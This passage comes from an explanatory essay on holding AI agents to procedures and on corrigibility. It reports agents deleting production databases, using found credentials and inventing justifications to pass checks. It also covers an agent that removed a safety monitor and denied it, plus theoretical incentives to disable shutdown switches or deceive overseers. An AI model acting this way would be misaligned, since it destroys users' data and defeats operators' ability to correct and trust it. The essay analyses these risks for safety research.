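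None of these accounts mentions an instruction that Kiro broke, or anyone telling it to leave the environment in place, so the relevant instruction may have been missing. The only failure Amazon itself acknowledges is excessive access. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, that could well be the root cause, since an operator could have corrected it beforehand. But excessive access explains only why the agent could delete the environment, not why it chose deletion as the remedy, which an ordinary developer tool would not have done. Recreating an environment, like replacing a pump and its control box together, can clear many faults without a diagnosis. This shortcut is reasonable on a test system but harmful on one that customers are using.

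The third case affected PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane describes how a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and the backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that two sets of credentials didn't match. According to a post on Bubbles, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file.

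Crane says the agent later listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details from the chatbot itself, and a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of which instructions it had or why it acted. The evidence that the agent had too much access is stronger. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't realise that it could also delete production data, so the company could hardly have written a rule about that danger.

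Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The hosting company, Railway, stored the backups on the same volume as the live data and let a single request delete both without confirmation. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data. A token limited to managing web addresses would have prevented the deletion even if the agent disobeyed its instructions.

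## Enforcing a procedure in software and allowing departures from it

Lemkin's freeze on changes could work only if Replit's agent followed it, whereas limits on an agent's access apply whether or not it follows instructions. Developers' other methods of holding an agent to a procedure rely on the model's compliance to different degrees.

### Five ways to bind an agent

Suppose an agent runs the well pump through electronic sensors and switches, and the owner wants it to measure the motor current before restarting the motor. The weakest way to impose this rule is to put it in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model may overlook the rule in a long document or give it less weight than the request to restore the water.

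The owner could state more explicitly that the agent MUST measure the current and MAY inspect the wiring first. The model can still fail to follow such words, and Schabert and Peters found that they had almost no effect by themselves.

A scheduler enforces a procedure more strongly because software controls the order of the steps, as in StepFly. For the pump, the scheduler would assign the restart only after the current had been measured. The AI could still restart the motor too early if its tools for measuring the current can also switch on the motor.

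Software can check every tool call before it takes effect and block any that breaks a rule. The agent can then investigate in any order, but a restart command without a current reading never reaches the motor. Removing access is the strongest measure, because an agent with a read-only connection can't restart the motor even if the rules contain a mistake.

Stronger enforcement also makes justified departures harder. An agent can skip a pointless check if only a prompt requires it, but an agent without access to the motor can't restart it even when a restart is safe and the house needs water. Strong enforcement therefore suits actions that are rarely right and hard to undo, and is seldom needed for the order of harmless checks.

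### Turning a manual into rules for software

Most systems that check tool calls rely on fixed rules or on a second language model that judges each call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to interpret text but leaves the decision about each call to ordinary software. In its example, a manual for booking business trips says that employees must check the distance before booking, may not fly less than 500 km, and may book business class only if they have an urgent reason and economy is full. A traveller asks for a business-class ticket from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

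Before any agent starts work, a language model translates the manual into formulas in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for rules about the order of events. For a trip from x to y, the rule about checking the distance becomes

¬(train(x, y) ∨ flight(x, y)) W checked(x, y)

Here ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". W means the left side must stay true until the right side happens, or forever if it never does. The agent therefore can't book a train or a flight until it has checked the distance. Because the formula specifies the route, checking the distance to Montreal doesn't permit a booking to Chicago.

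Another formula, F(train_ok(x, y) ∨ flight_ok(x, y)), requires that a booking eventually succeed. Without it, an agent could comply by checking the distance and stopping. Separate constraints cover the details of a call, such as the class of the ticket.

A second model writes sample sequences of calls and labels each one compliant or not. Software compares these labels with the formulas' results, and the models revise whichever seems wrong. A third model resolves disagreements by consulting the manual.

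Software then turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses a tool call, and the environment returns a result that the agent can't control. Each position in the game records what the rules still require. The software works out which calls would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and MENTOR blocks them.

For example, a manual might require anyone who pulls up a pump to reinstall it the same day. An agent that pulls up the pump before checking for spare parts hasn't broken a rule yet, but if the parts are missing, it can't finish the job within the rules. Pulling up the pump first is therefore unsafe, even if the parts are usually available.

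In the travel game, the only useful first move is to check the distance. Booking or declaring the task finished is unsafe at that point. Once the agent learns that Chicago is 700 km away, it can book a flight, and once the booking succeeds, it can finish. It may make any other safe call along the way, so MENTOR leaves more to the agent's judgment than a scheduler that fixes the whole sequence.

Requests and some tool results arrive as ordinary prose. While the agent works, another language model, the *labeller*, converts them into the terms the formulas use, such as "at least 500 km".

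### Guidance as well as blocking

When MENTOR blocks the business-class booking, it also returns the rule the booking broke and a corrected call for an economy ticket. If the agent makes a safe call but still has work to do, MENTOR adds a reminder and suggests a call that would move the task forward.

Without this guidance, agents can stall. Anand and colleagues tried a similar booking task with AgentSpec, which blocks calls using fixed rules. It blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs, and in five of the runs the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, gives reasons for its refusals, but the reasons can be wrong. In one run it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because the agent hadn't obtained a confirmation that the manual requires only for certain tasks.

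A badly worded refusal can encourage cheating. The booking tool's error message mentioned that business class required an urgent reason, and agents without MENTOR often invented one in response. MENTOR suggests economy before the agent sees that message.

Weak models may ignore the advice. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, sometimes repeated a blocked call instead of making the suggested one. If developers can access the probabilities a model uses to choose each token (a short piece of text), MENTOR can intervene while the model is writing the call. It sets the probability to zero for tokens that can lead only to forbidden tools. It adds 0.5 to the probability of tokens that begin a useful call, or 1.0 at the next step if the agent still hasn't made that call, and so on, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. If nothing is forbidden, a useful token that would have had a 10 percent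 probability at each step has a 40 percent probability at the first step and 55 percent at the second.

In four task sets, this version raised the share of tasks that Llama completed in all five attempts from roughly 5–20 percent to 30–60 percent. On another benchmark, AgentOrca, written advice worked better for all four models tested, including Llama.

### Machine-checked tests of compliance

To measure such gains, researchers need a reliable way to tell whether an agent complied. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) had already introduced a method for turning manuals into tests. The software selects related passages from a manual, and a language model invents a task they govern, such as handling an employee's request for an in-stock monitor.

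The model then separately writes a list of checks on the agent's tool calls and a *world model*, which describes when each tool may run and what it changes. The checks require, for example, that the agent look in the inventory before assigning someone to fetch the monitor, and that it never create a purchase order. Either the checks or the world model could be wrong, so a *solver*, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for disagreements between them. It searches for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes every check but breaks the world model, or that fits the world model but fails exactly one check. A model proposes repairs, software applies them, and the search runs again for up to five rounds.

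Of the 703 tasks the software generated, 297 passed the final automatic audit. The researchers read these and removed 12, leaving 285 tasks in six domains. They found no case where the model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the world model. That would be the most serious kind of mistake, because the solver can detect only disagreements between the two. The solver also misses any conflict that takes more than 16 calls to appear.

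Anand and colleagues ran six models on the tasks. In 76 percent of the failed checks, the agent never made a required call, and blocking bad calls can't fix that kind of failure.

Checking the details of each call also exposes runs that were wrongly counted as successful. In SOP-Bench's patient intake procedure, the mock registration tool returns the stored answer whatever the agent enters. Anand and colleagues found that in 68 percent of the runs by the open-weight model Qwen3 that the benchmark counted as successful, the agent had registered the patient with details that didn't match its own lookups. With MENTOR's written advice, no successful run had this problem.

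### How much MENTOR helped

The table shows results for two commercial models on four MANTRA domains, without MENTOR and with its written advice. Each domain had 43 to 57 tasks, and the models attempted each task five times. A run was successful only if it passed every check, including those for completing the task. (Sneaky Sasquatch is a video game, and its tasks follow a guide to playing a doctor.)

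| Model and domain | Tasks solved in all five runs | Success in an average run | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, company operations | 62% → 77% | 72% → 82% | 81% → 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, company operations | 64% → 72% | 76% → 78% | 89% → 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 71% → 77% | 95% → 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sneaky Sasquatch | 58% → 72% | 71% → 80% | 88% → 86% |
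| GPT-5.4 mini, retail | 21% → 40% | 39% → 53% | 61% → 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, retail | 23% → 26% | 29% → 41% | 42% → 60% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 34% → 61% | 47% → 65% | 73% → 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, airline | 55% → 64% | 67% → 67% | 75% → 70% |

MENTOR mainly made the models more consistent. On the airline tasks, Haiku's average success rate stayed the same, but the number of tasks it solved in all five runs rose. In five of the eight rows, the share of tasks solved at least once fell.

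These falls are small enough to be due to chance, but they may have another cause. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, five of the six models tested solved exactly 86 percent at least once with written advice. On the other six tasks, MENTOR's version of the manual may conflict with the tests, so that an agent following the advice would fail. This is only a guess, because the published figures don't show whether the models failed the same tasks, and two models reached 91 percent with the token version.

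Weaker models often gained more. On AgentOrca's banking tasks, the share solved in all five runs rose from 0 to 76 percent for Llama and from 82 to 90 percent for the more capable Qwen3.6. AgentOrca is also a more independent test because it came from a different research team, while the same researchers built both MENTOR and MANTRA. Guidance seems less important for a model that can find an alternative by itself. On the company operations tasks, Qwen3.6 averaged 84 percent success with AgentSpec and 79 percent with MENTOR's advice.

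### What a formal guarantee covers

Once MENTOR has its formulas and labels, software can determine exactly which calls comply with them, but this guarantee covers only the encoded manual. Agreement between the models that translate the manual is evidence, but not proof, that the encoding is accurate. Qwen3 solved 64 percent of the company operations tasks in all three runs with Claude Opus 5 as the translator, but only 34 percent with some other models' translations.

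The labeller can also be wrong. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, Qwen3 solved 80 percent of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks in all three runs. With several open-weight models as the labeller, it solved between 2 and 7 percent. A poor labeller made MENTOR much worse than no enforcement, since Qwen3 without MENTOR had solved 33 percent, even though it had to succeed in five runs rather than three. With a small model that the researchers trained for labelling, Qwen3 with MENTOR solved 68 percent.

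MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it can't detect whether an agent gives a pump technician the wrong instruction in a message. It also requires completion only up to a limit, which was 25 tool calls in the MANTRA tests. After that, it let an agent finish with work outstanding.

Guaranteeing that an agent follows a manual doesn't make the manual sound, either. If a developer encoded the five-question pump tree, which omits the control box, MENTOR would enforce that omission. An agent that discovered a failed box might have to replace a working motor before it could finish. MENTOR can allow an exception only if the manual's writers think of it and the translation includes it in the formulas.

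### Written permission to depart

Nuclear and aviation regulators have written exceptions for emergencies that nobody can list in advance. In a 1982 proposal, the NRC explained that its rules at the time never allowed departures from a nuclear plant's licence. At Three Mile Island, the crew needed to isolate tanks that could have pushed nitrogen into the reactor core, but the plant's technical specifications prohibited this while the reactor system was still under substantial pressure. Nobody had foreseen the need when the plant got its licence.

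The rule that followed, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets plants depart from their licences in an emergency. Paragraph 50.54(y), also in NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses*, requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the action beforehand.

*§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the eCFR (the US government's online text of federal regulations), sets the one-hour deadline for telling the NRC. NRC guidance also requires a written report.

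Pilots have more freedom. 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) lets the pilot in command depart from any of the general flight rules in that part of the regulations during an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the remote pilot of a drone the same kind of authority over the drone rules.

| | Nuclear plant | Aircraft |
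|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Emergency in which public health and safety need immediate action | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action |
| Limit | Reasonable action, when no adequate permitted alternative is immediately apparent | Only as far as the emergency requires |
| Approver | At least a licensed senior operator | The pilot in command |
| Report | To the NRC within an hour, then in writing | In writing, if the aviation authority asks |

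Both triggers describe a kind of situation instead of listing faults, so they can cover emergencies that nobody anticipated. This also makes them somewhat vague. The NRC acknowledged in 1982 that its proposal gave plants little guidance on recognising when they could depart from their licences.

It also recognised that plants were reluctant to break licence conditions, even to respond to an emergency. It therefore planned to review each departure afterwards but to take enforcement action only if the plant had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. Having to report a departure is less likely to discourage justified ones if an honest mistake doesn't lead to punishment.

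The two industries agree less about who should approve a departure. In 1982, NRC commissioner Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to decide, because he understood that ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the technical specifications. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, gives more weight to rank, passing the decision to more senior staff if they are available, even if they don't hold an operator's licence.

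### A guide with a false precondition

An AI agent could have similar permission to depart from a procedure. The protocol in this example is made up and untested.

A shop's online payment service starts returning errors an hour after a new release. Under the troubleshooting guide, the agent should search the error logs, check memory use, compare the service with the bank's system, and then roll back the release. The guide applies only if the previous release can read the current database, a precondition stated in its first line. The agent finds that the new release changed how the database stores orders, so the previous release can't read them. A rollback could cause a complete outage, whereas now only some payments are failing.

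The trigger for a departure is this recorded evidence that the precondition is false. A hunch that the guide is wrong wouldn't be enough. The agent's permissions are then as follows:

| Permission | What it covers | How software enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| May reorder | The guide's three checks, since none changes the service or needs another's result | The scheduler allows them in any order |
| May add | Up to 20 read-only queries, such as counting errors by payment method | The agent's credentials are read-only, with a query limit |
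| Must ask | Rolling back, restarting, switching off a new feature, or skipping a check that the guide requires before a repair | A call checker blocks the action until the on-call engineer approves that exact call |
| May never do | Deleting data or backups, using credentials that it finds, or changing the guide, the incident log or its own permissions | The agent has no access to these functions, and its tools accept only the credentials it was given |

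The query limit is there because even reading data can slow down a service that is already having problems. Apart from that slowdown, a mistaken extra check does very little harm, so the agent doesn't have to be good at recognising faults the procedure doesn't cover. In the model's terms, the required ratio d/f is low for an extra check and much higher for a rollback.

Suppose the agent's added query shows that only payments through a new method are failing. The agent then asks the engineer for permission to switch off that method. The request includes the query result, the evidence against a rollback, and the command that would reverse the change. If the engineer doesn't reply, the agent continues its read-only checks and alerts the next engineer, but doesn't treat silence as approval.

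After the engineer approves the change and the errors stop, the agent reports the departure to the guide's owner. The owner can then add a branch for releases that change the database, so the guide covers this fault next time.

### Slow approvals and automatic approvals

One objection is that waiting for approval prolongs the outage. The NRC faced a similar problem after a review group proposed that the most senior plant and NRC staff available should agree to any departure. The NRC decided not to require its own staff's agreement because there might be no time to get it, the requirement would shift responsibility for safety away from the plant, and NRC staff at the site might not be qualified to judge. It still required approval from someone at the plant.

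A company can likewise leave the decision to the engineer on call instead of a distant manager, and let the agent keep investigating while it waits. Whether approval is worth the delay depends on how often it prevents a mistake. If approval takes five minutes and a wrong rollback adds two hours to an outage, approval saves time overall only if it prevents a wrong rollback in more than one of every 24 requests. If one request in ten is wrong, the engineer must catch at least 42 percent of the wrong ones. This calculation leaves out the time lost when the engineer rejects good requests, which would raise the required percentage.

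When even five minutes is too long to wait, the team can approve a narrow, reversible action in advance, such as pausing new payments. This resembles the pilot's authority, but the pilot is also directly responsible for the flight. An agent can't take responsibility in that sense, so the people who give it standing permission must take responsibility for what it does with that permission.

The other objection is that engineers may start approving requests out of habit. Someone who has seen 50 sensible requests in a row may barely read the next one. Kahneman and Klein give evidence that people become less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions. This suggests the risk is real, but it doesn't show how many wrong requests engineers would approve. In the rollback example, approval would do more harm than good if the engineer caught fewer than 42 percent of the wrong requests.

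A second approver adds little if both people approve by habit. A language model in that role wouldn't get bored, but its decisions might be inconsistent. On the business-class task, DynaGuard blocked the agent's initial request in 12 runs and allowed it in two others.

The protocol reduces the problem by letting the agent run harmless checks without asking, so the engineer sees fewer requests and has more reason to read each one. The team can also measure the engineer's attention by occasionally submitting a request it knows is wrong, using software to block the action if the engineer approves it. If engineers approve too many of these, the team can withdraw the agent's access to that action and have an engineer carry it out instead.

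## What following procedures does and does not show about corrigibility

Requiring an agent to ask before departing from a procedure works only if the agent accepts the engineer's answer. Software can block an unapproved rollback, but it can't block every way an agent might mislead an engineer or keep a faulty guide in use. A supervisor therefore has reason to care whether the agent is corrigible as well as whether it follows procedures, and evidence of one isn't necessarily evidence of the other.

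### Four requirements and four agents

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They list four minimum requirements:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
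4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even if it modifies itself or creates other agents.

These requirements concern people's control over the agent, and an agent could meet all four while doing its job badly. Suppose four agents look after well pumps, each with the five-question tree:

| What the agent does | Follows the tree? | Corrigible? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks all five questions, and accepts a sixth when the owner adds one about the control box | Yes | Yes, on this evidence |
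| Asks all five questions, but locks the file when the owner tries to add a sixth | Yes | No |
| Skips the wiring check because the current already points to a jam, but stops when the owner tells it to | No | Yes, on this evidence |
| Skips the wiring check and disables the remote switch so that the owner can't interrupt | No | No |

The first two agents have identical records until the owner tries to change the tree. If both kinds of agent follow the tree 98 percent of the time, even a thousand clean runs won't help the owner tell which kind she has. Deception could make the record even more misleading. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong goal might behave as its programmers intend only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

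The third agent scores worse on adherence, but its owner can stop it. Skipping checks is still a concern. The agents in SOP-Bench that reached correct answers without the required checks put the result ahead of a constraint, a habit that would be dangerous if the constraint protected someone's control over the agent. But nobody tried to stop or correct those agents during the runs, so their scores don't show how they would have responded.

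The owner could test corrigibility more directly by changing the tree in the middle of a job, or by ordering the agent to stop just before it succeeds. A rule that the agent must stop when she presses a red button isn't enough, because that rule is itself a procedure that doesn't cover every case. If the button is broken and she phones instead, an agent that merely follows the rule may carry on, whereas a corrigible agent would stop and tell her about the button.

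### Why an agent might resist correction

An agent can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. Suppose its only goal is to keep water flowing, and the owner wants to change that goal to saving electricity. The change would mean less water, so preventing it serves the agent's current goal. This is true even if the agent knows the owner always meant it to save electricity.

Soares and colleagues prove that the obvious remedy, rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, causes problems because of the size of the reward. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that running the pump is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down on command is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance that the owner will press the button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 on average. If disabling it lowers the value of running the pump by 1, disabling it is worth 9, so the agent has a reason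 to do it.

If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15, but making sure that the owner presses it is worth 20. The agent might then damage something to alarm her into pressing it. The agent gains nothing by influencing her decision only when shutting down is worth exactly as much as carrying on. But it then also gains nothing by repairing a broken button, so making the two values equal doesn't meet the third requirement. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and found none that met all their conditions for safe shutdown.

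Their proofs concern agents that maximise a fixed score. A language model doesn't necessarily do that, so the proofs describe an incentive that training might produce, but don't show that every troubleshooting agent has it.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions that would give an agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot tries to benefit a human but isn't sure what she values. It is considering an action worth U to her. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and let her decide.

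If she knows U and chooses rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The value of deferring to her is therefore

E[max(U, 0)]

where E is the average over the values that the robot considers possible. Acting alone is worth E[U]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than zero, its average can't be less than the value of acting or of stopping. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either helpful or harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the rule that free information never makes a decision worse on average. For a pump agent, the owner's answer works like an extra test.

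Suppose the agent is considering restarting a pump. If the motor is free to turn, the restart is worth 10. If the pump has jammed, the restart burns out the motor, a loss of 30. If the agent is 70 percent confident that the motor is free, the expected value of restarting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. A perfectly informed owner would allow the restart only if the motor is free, so the expected value of deferring to her is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

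Now suppose she errs 10 percent of the time, both when she should allow the restart and when she should stop it. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 30 = 5.4, still far better than acting alone. The table shows how the values of deferring and acting alone change as the agent becomes more confident, while stopping is always worth zero.

| Agent's confidence | Act alone | Defer, owner never errs | Defer, owner errs 10% of the time | Defer, owner errs 20% of the time |
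|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −2.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 7.9 |

At 95 percent confidence, the agent should still defer to an owner who errs 10 percent of the time, but acting alone beats deferring to one who errs 20 percent of the time, by 8.0 to 7.3. At 99 percent, acting alone beats deferring to either owner. Consulting an owner becomes less useful as the agent's confidence rises, even though her error rate stays the same, because the agent expects fewer of its restarts to need stopping and her mistakes would mostly block good ones.

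Deference that rests only on this calculation therefore weakens as the agent's confidence grows. That is reasonable if the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the calculation also gives an overconfident agent little reason to defer, even though that agent most needs correction. An agent that is 99 percent confident but right only 70 percent of the time will act alone and average −2, when deferring to the owner who errs 10 percent of the time would have averaged 5.4.

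Designers can't solve this by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of available actions. They want the agent's uncertainty to match the real uncertainty, which is hard to achieve for faults nobody anticipated.

The flat error rates in the pump example are a simplification. In the original model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human errors and any robot beliefs, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice. In the original game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult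 them and then decide for itself. A troubleshooting agent usually has many other sources, including logs, sensors and old incident reports.

A deeper difficulty is that the designers may be wrong about how the agent should learn what people value. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. It might learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty makes it open to evidence about what produces satisfaction, but not to the correction that maximising satisfaction is the wrong goal.

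### Limits that don't need the agent's agreement

One response is to rely as little as possible on the agent's reasons for deferring. Read-only credentials prevent an agent from deleting a database, whether the agent is obedient, mistaken or deceptive. The supervisor doesn't need to know how confident the agent is or what it is trying to achieve.

Soares and colleagues object to relying on restraints for an agent that already has an incentive to deceive its programmers. Blocking one way around the restraints gives the agent a reason to look for another, and an agent more intelligent than its designers might find one they had missed. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They think the designers should have built an agent that never looks for a way around the restraints.

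*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a case OpenAI had disclosed in which an agent removed a safety monitor and later denied doing so. The brief account doesn't establish the agent's motive, but it shows that a monitor is a weak restraint if the agent can change it.

A defender of imposed limits can reply that nobody yet knows how to confirm that an agent has no incentive to resist. Until someone does, giving up the limits would mean trusting an untested disposition. Limits also guard against honest mistakes, which good motives don't prevent. The deletion at PocketOS may have been such a mistake. This reply is convincing for agents with a few well-defined tools, but weaker for an agent that can write and run its own programs, because its designers can no longer list all the ways it could get around the limits.

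Some restraints also aim to remove an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that offsets this incentive, and proved that it works in a mathematical model covering many possible environments. Agents in the model also have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. However, the proof assumes the environment isn't hostile. Holtman notes that a hostile environment may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features, and leaves open how to make an agent fail gracefully after a successful attack.

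### Trained judgment with a few firm limits

AI developers also try to train the disposition they want. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which relies mainly on values and judgment. Anthropic attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values into good actions. It also sets a few hard constraints and asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight.

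OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has moved some way in the same direction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, but must still respect what people intend and accept their oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a review of the changes, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) still sees a contrast between the two companies. He describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as concerned with character and virtue.

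In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI argues that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not fully anticipate, much as the pump tree fails when the control box breaks. It also argues that a model that privately decides what people "really" want replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI says the model should instead raise overlooked consequences and leave the decision to the person.

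The Spec treats shutdown and correction more strictly. According to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a comparison of the October version with the previous one by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a new principle requires the model to remain corrigible. It has the highest of the Spec's five levels of authority, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. The model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or stop it. It may raise disagreements through legitimate channels, but it may not override their legitimate decisions, even when it is confident in its own judgment. The principle also covers people's control over future models.

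Because of the words about confidence, deference doesn't depend on the calculation in the off-switch game. A model that complied would stop when an authorised engineer told it to, even if it was 99 percent sure that the repair would work and knew that she was wrong 20 percent of the time. It would lose some good repairs, but the engineer could still stop it when its confidence was misplaced.

Critics worry that training a model to care about outcomes may undermine its firm limits. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter reports the view that long-term goals make it easier for a model to conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. On this view, a model trained only to carry out its current instructions would have less reason to resist human control. A related concern is that a model that learns to refuse clearly unethical corrections may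 become less willing to accept legitimate ones.

The case for giving a model values is that obedience offers no protection when instructions are harmful or don't cover the situation. If an engineer tells a troubleshooting agent to hide evidence of a dangerous fault, a model with decent values might refuse, while one trained only to obey would comply. Refusing to take part is also different from resisting correction, since an agent can decline to alter a log and still let the engineer shut it down. Critics could accept this distinction and still doubt that training will make a model observe it reliably.

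Neither Anthropic's constitution nor OpenAI's Model Spec can show how a model actually behaves. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and Constantin reports that OpenAI has written that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The Spec requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task appears to be a simulation. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's reason is that tests can measure safety properly only if a model behaves the same way in training, evaluation and use. But a model that recognised a test and behaved well only during it would also appear to comply.

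### Making corrigibility the main aim

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to remove the competition between corrigibility and other goals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Built this way, the pump agent would repair the pump because the owner wanted it repaired. It would have no separate goal of keeping water flowing, so if she changed her mind, it would have no reason to argue for the old plan beyond informing her. In *0. CAST*, the overview of his earlier essay series, Harms argues that it is probably a mistake to train corrigibility as one desirable property among many.

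The proposal makes the choice of designated people extremely important. An agent that exists to empower its overseers could help them do serious harm, and would have no independent values to restrain it. Harms himself discusses the risks of corrigible AI. His supporters can reply that laws, courts and rival institutions already restrain people, however imperfectly, while nobody has comparable experience of restraining a powerful agent with mistaken values of its own. That may be a good reason to prefer corrigible agents, but safety would then depend heavily on those institutions, particularly if a few people control very capable systems.

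Developers also may not be able to train this objective precisely enough. If training comes close but leaves the agent with some other goal, the agent again has reasons to resist correction. An agent trained to give its owner more control might, for example, stop her from delegating decisions because it counts delegation as a loss of control. Experiments would help show how serious this problem is, but Harms told Wiblin in an interview recorded in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed from the idea.

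Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the task as an objective but separates its reward from corrigibility, which takes priority. In the pump example, a designer could add 100 points for accepting the owner's decision. The restart is worth between −30 and 10 points, so no possible result would make up for overriding her. The gap between 8.0 for acting and 7.3 for deferring would no longer matter.

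Soares and colleagues had already criticised the similar idea of adding penalties for deceiving programmers or blocking the shutdown button. They argued that an agent would look for exotic ways of influencing people that fell outside the definition of deception. The 100 points have the same weakness. If accepting the owner's decision means waiting for her approval, an agent might earn the points by sending her a misleading request. A ranking that protects her control therefore also has to put honesty above the task, and define honesty well enough to rule out such tactics.

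Ranking objectives improves on ordinary penalties in one respect, because a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a penalty but not a higher-ranked objective. Nayebi proves that the higher objectives can keep their priority even if the agent has learned them with some error, but we still need to find out how large that error is in a particular model. Nayebi also shows that no general method can verify the safety of an arbitrary agent after someone has tampered with it, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

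### What human troubleshooters can't show

The studies of technicians and operators can't settle the disagreement between these positions, because they measured competence among people who broadly shared the goal of getting the equipment to work or keeping the plant safe. Two nuclear crews wrongly decided against safety injection because they had misread the situation, and nobody suspected them of wanting to damage the reactor.

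The model's d and f therefore measure how well a troubleshooter recognises that a procedure doesn't fit, not what the troubleshooter wants to do with the freedom to depart from it. Better recognition could be harmful in an agent with other goals, because the agent would know more precisely when a departure would look justified.

Even rare misuse of discretion could outweigh its benefits. The technician in the earlier example faces 1,000 faults, 900 of them covered, and gains six repairs overall from 150 departures. Suppose an equally skilled agent uses one departure in 100 for some other purpose, each time doing as much harm as ten failed repairs. The expected harm equals 15 failed repairs, which turns the gain of six into a loss of nine. One misused departure in 250 would cancel the gain. An experiment with a few dozen participants would probably miss behaviour that rare, even if some participants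 had other goals.

Economists offer a closer comparison, because they study how a company can get employees to act in its interest when their own interests differ, as with the contractor who earns money on every new motor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an artificial agent has no inherent conflict with its user. The conflict arises because designers can't specify in advance a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation. They compare this to an incomplete contract, which leaves some circumstances out. The pump tree is also incomplete, but where it leaves the troubleshooter without instructions, an incomplete reward can give an agent a reason to do the wrong thing.

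Researchers could make the human studies more relevant to this problem by paying some technicians for each part they replaced and others a fixed wage, then comparing how the two groups departed from procedure. Technicians would still differ from AI models in important ways. A technician who abuses her discretion risks losing her job or licence, and colleagues who may not share her motives may notice. Copies of one model may all have the same flaw, so a second copy that checks the first could approve a departure for the same bad reason.

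Findings about the procedures themselves carry over more easily. The nuclear instructions to turn pumps off and then on again would trap an agent that followed them literally, whatever its goals and even if it was willing to let someone stop it.
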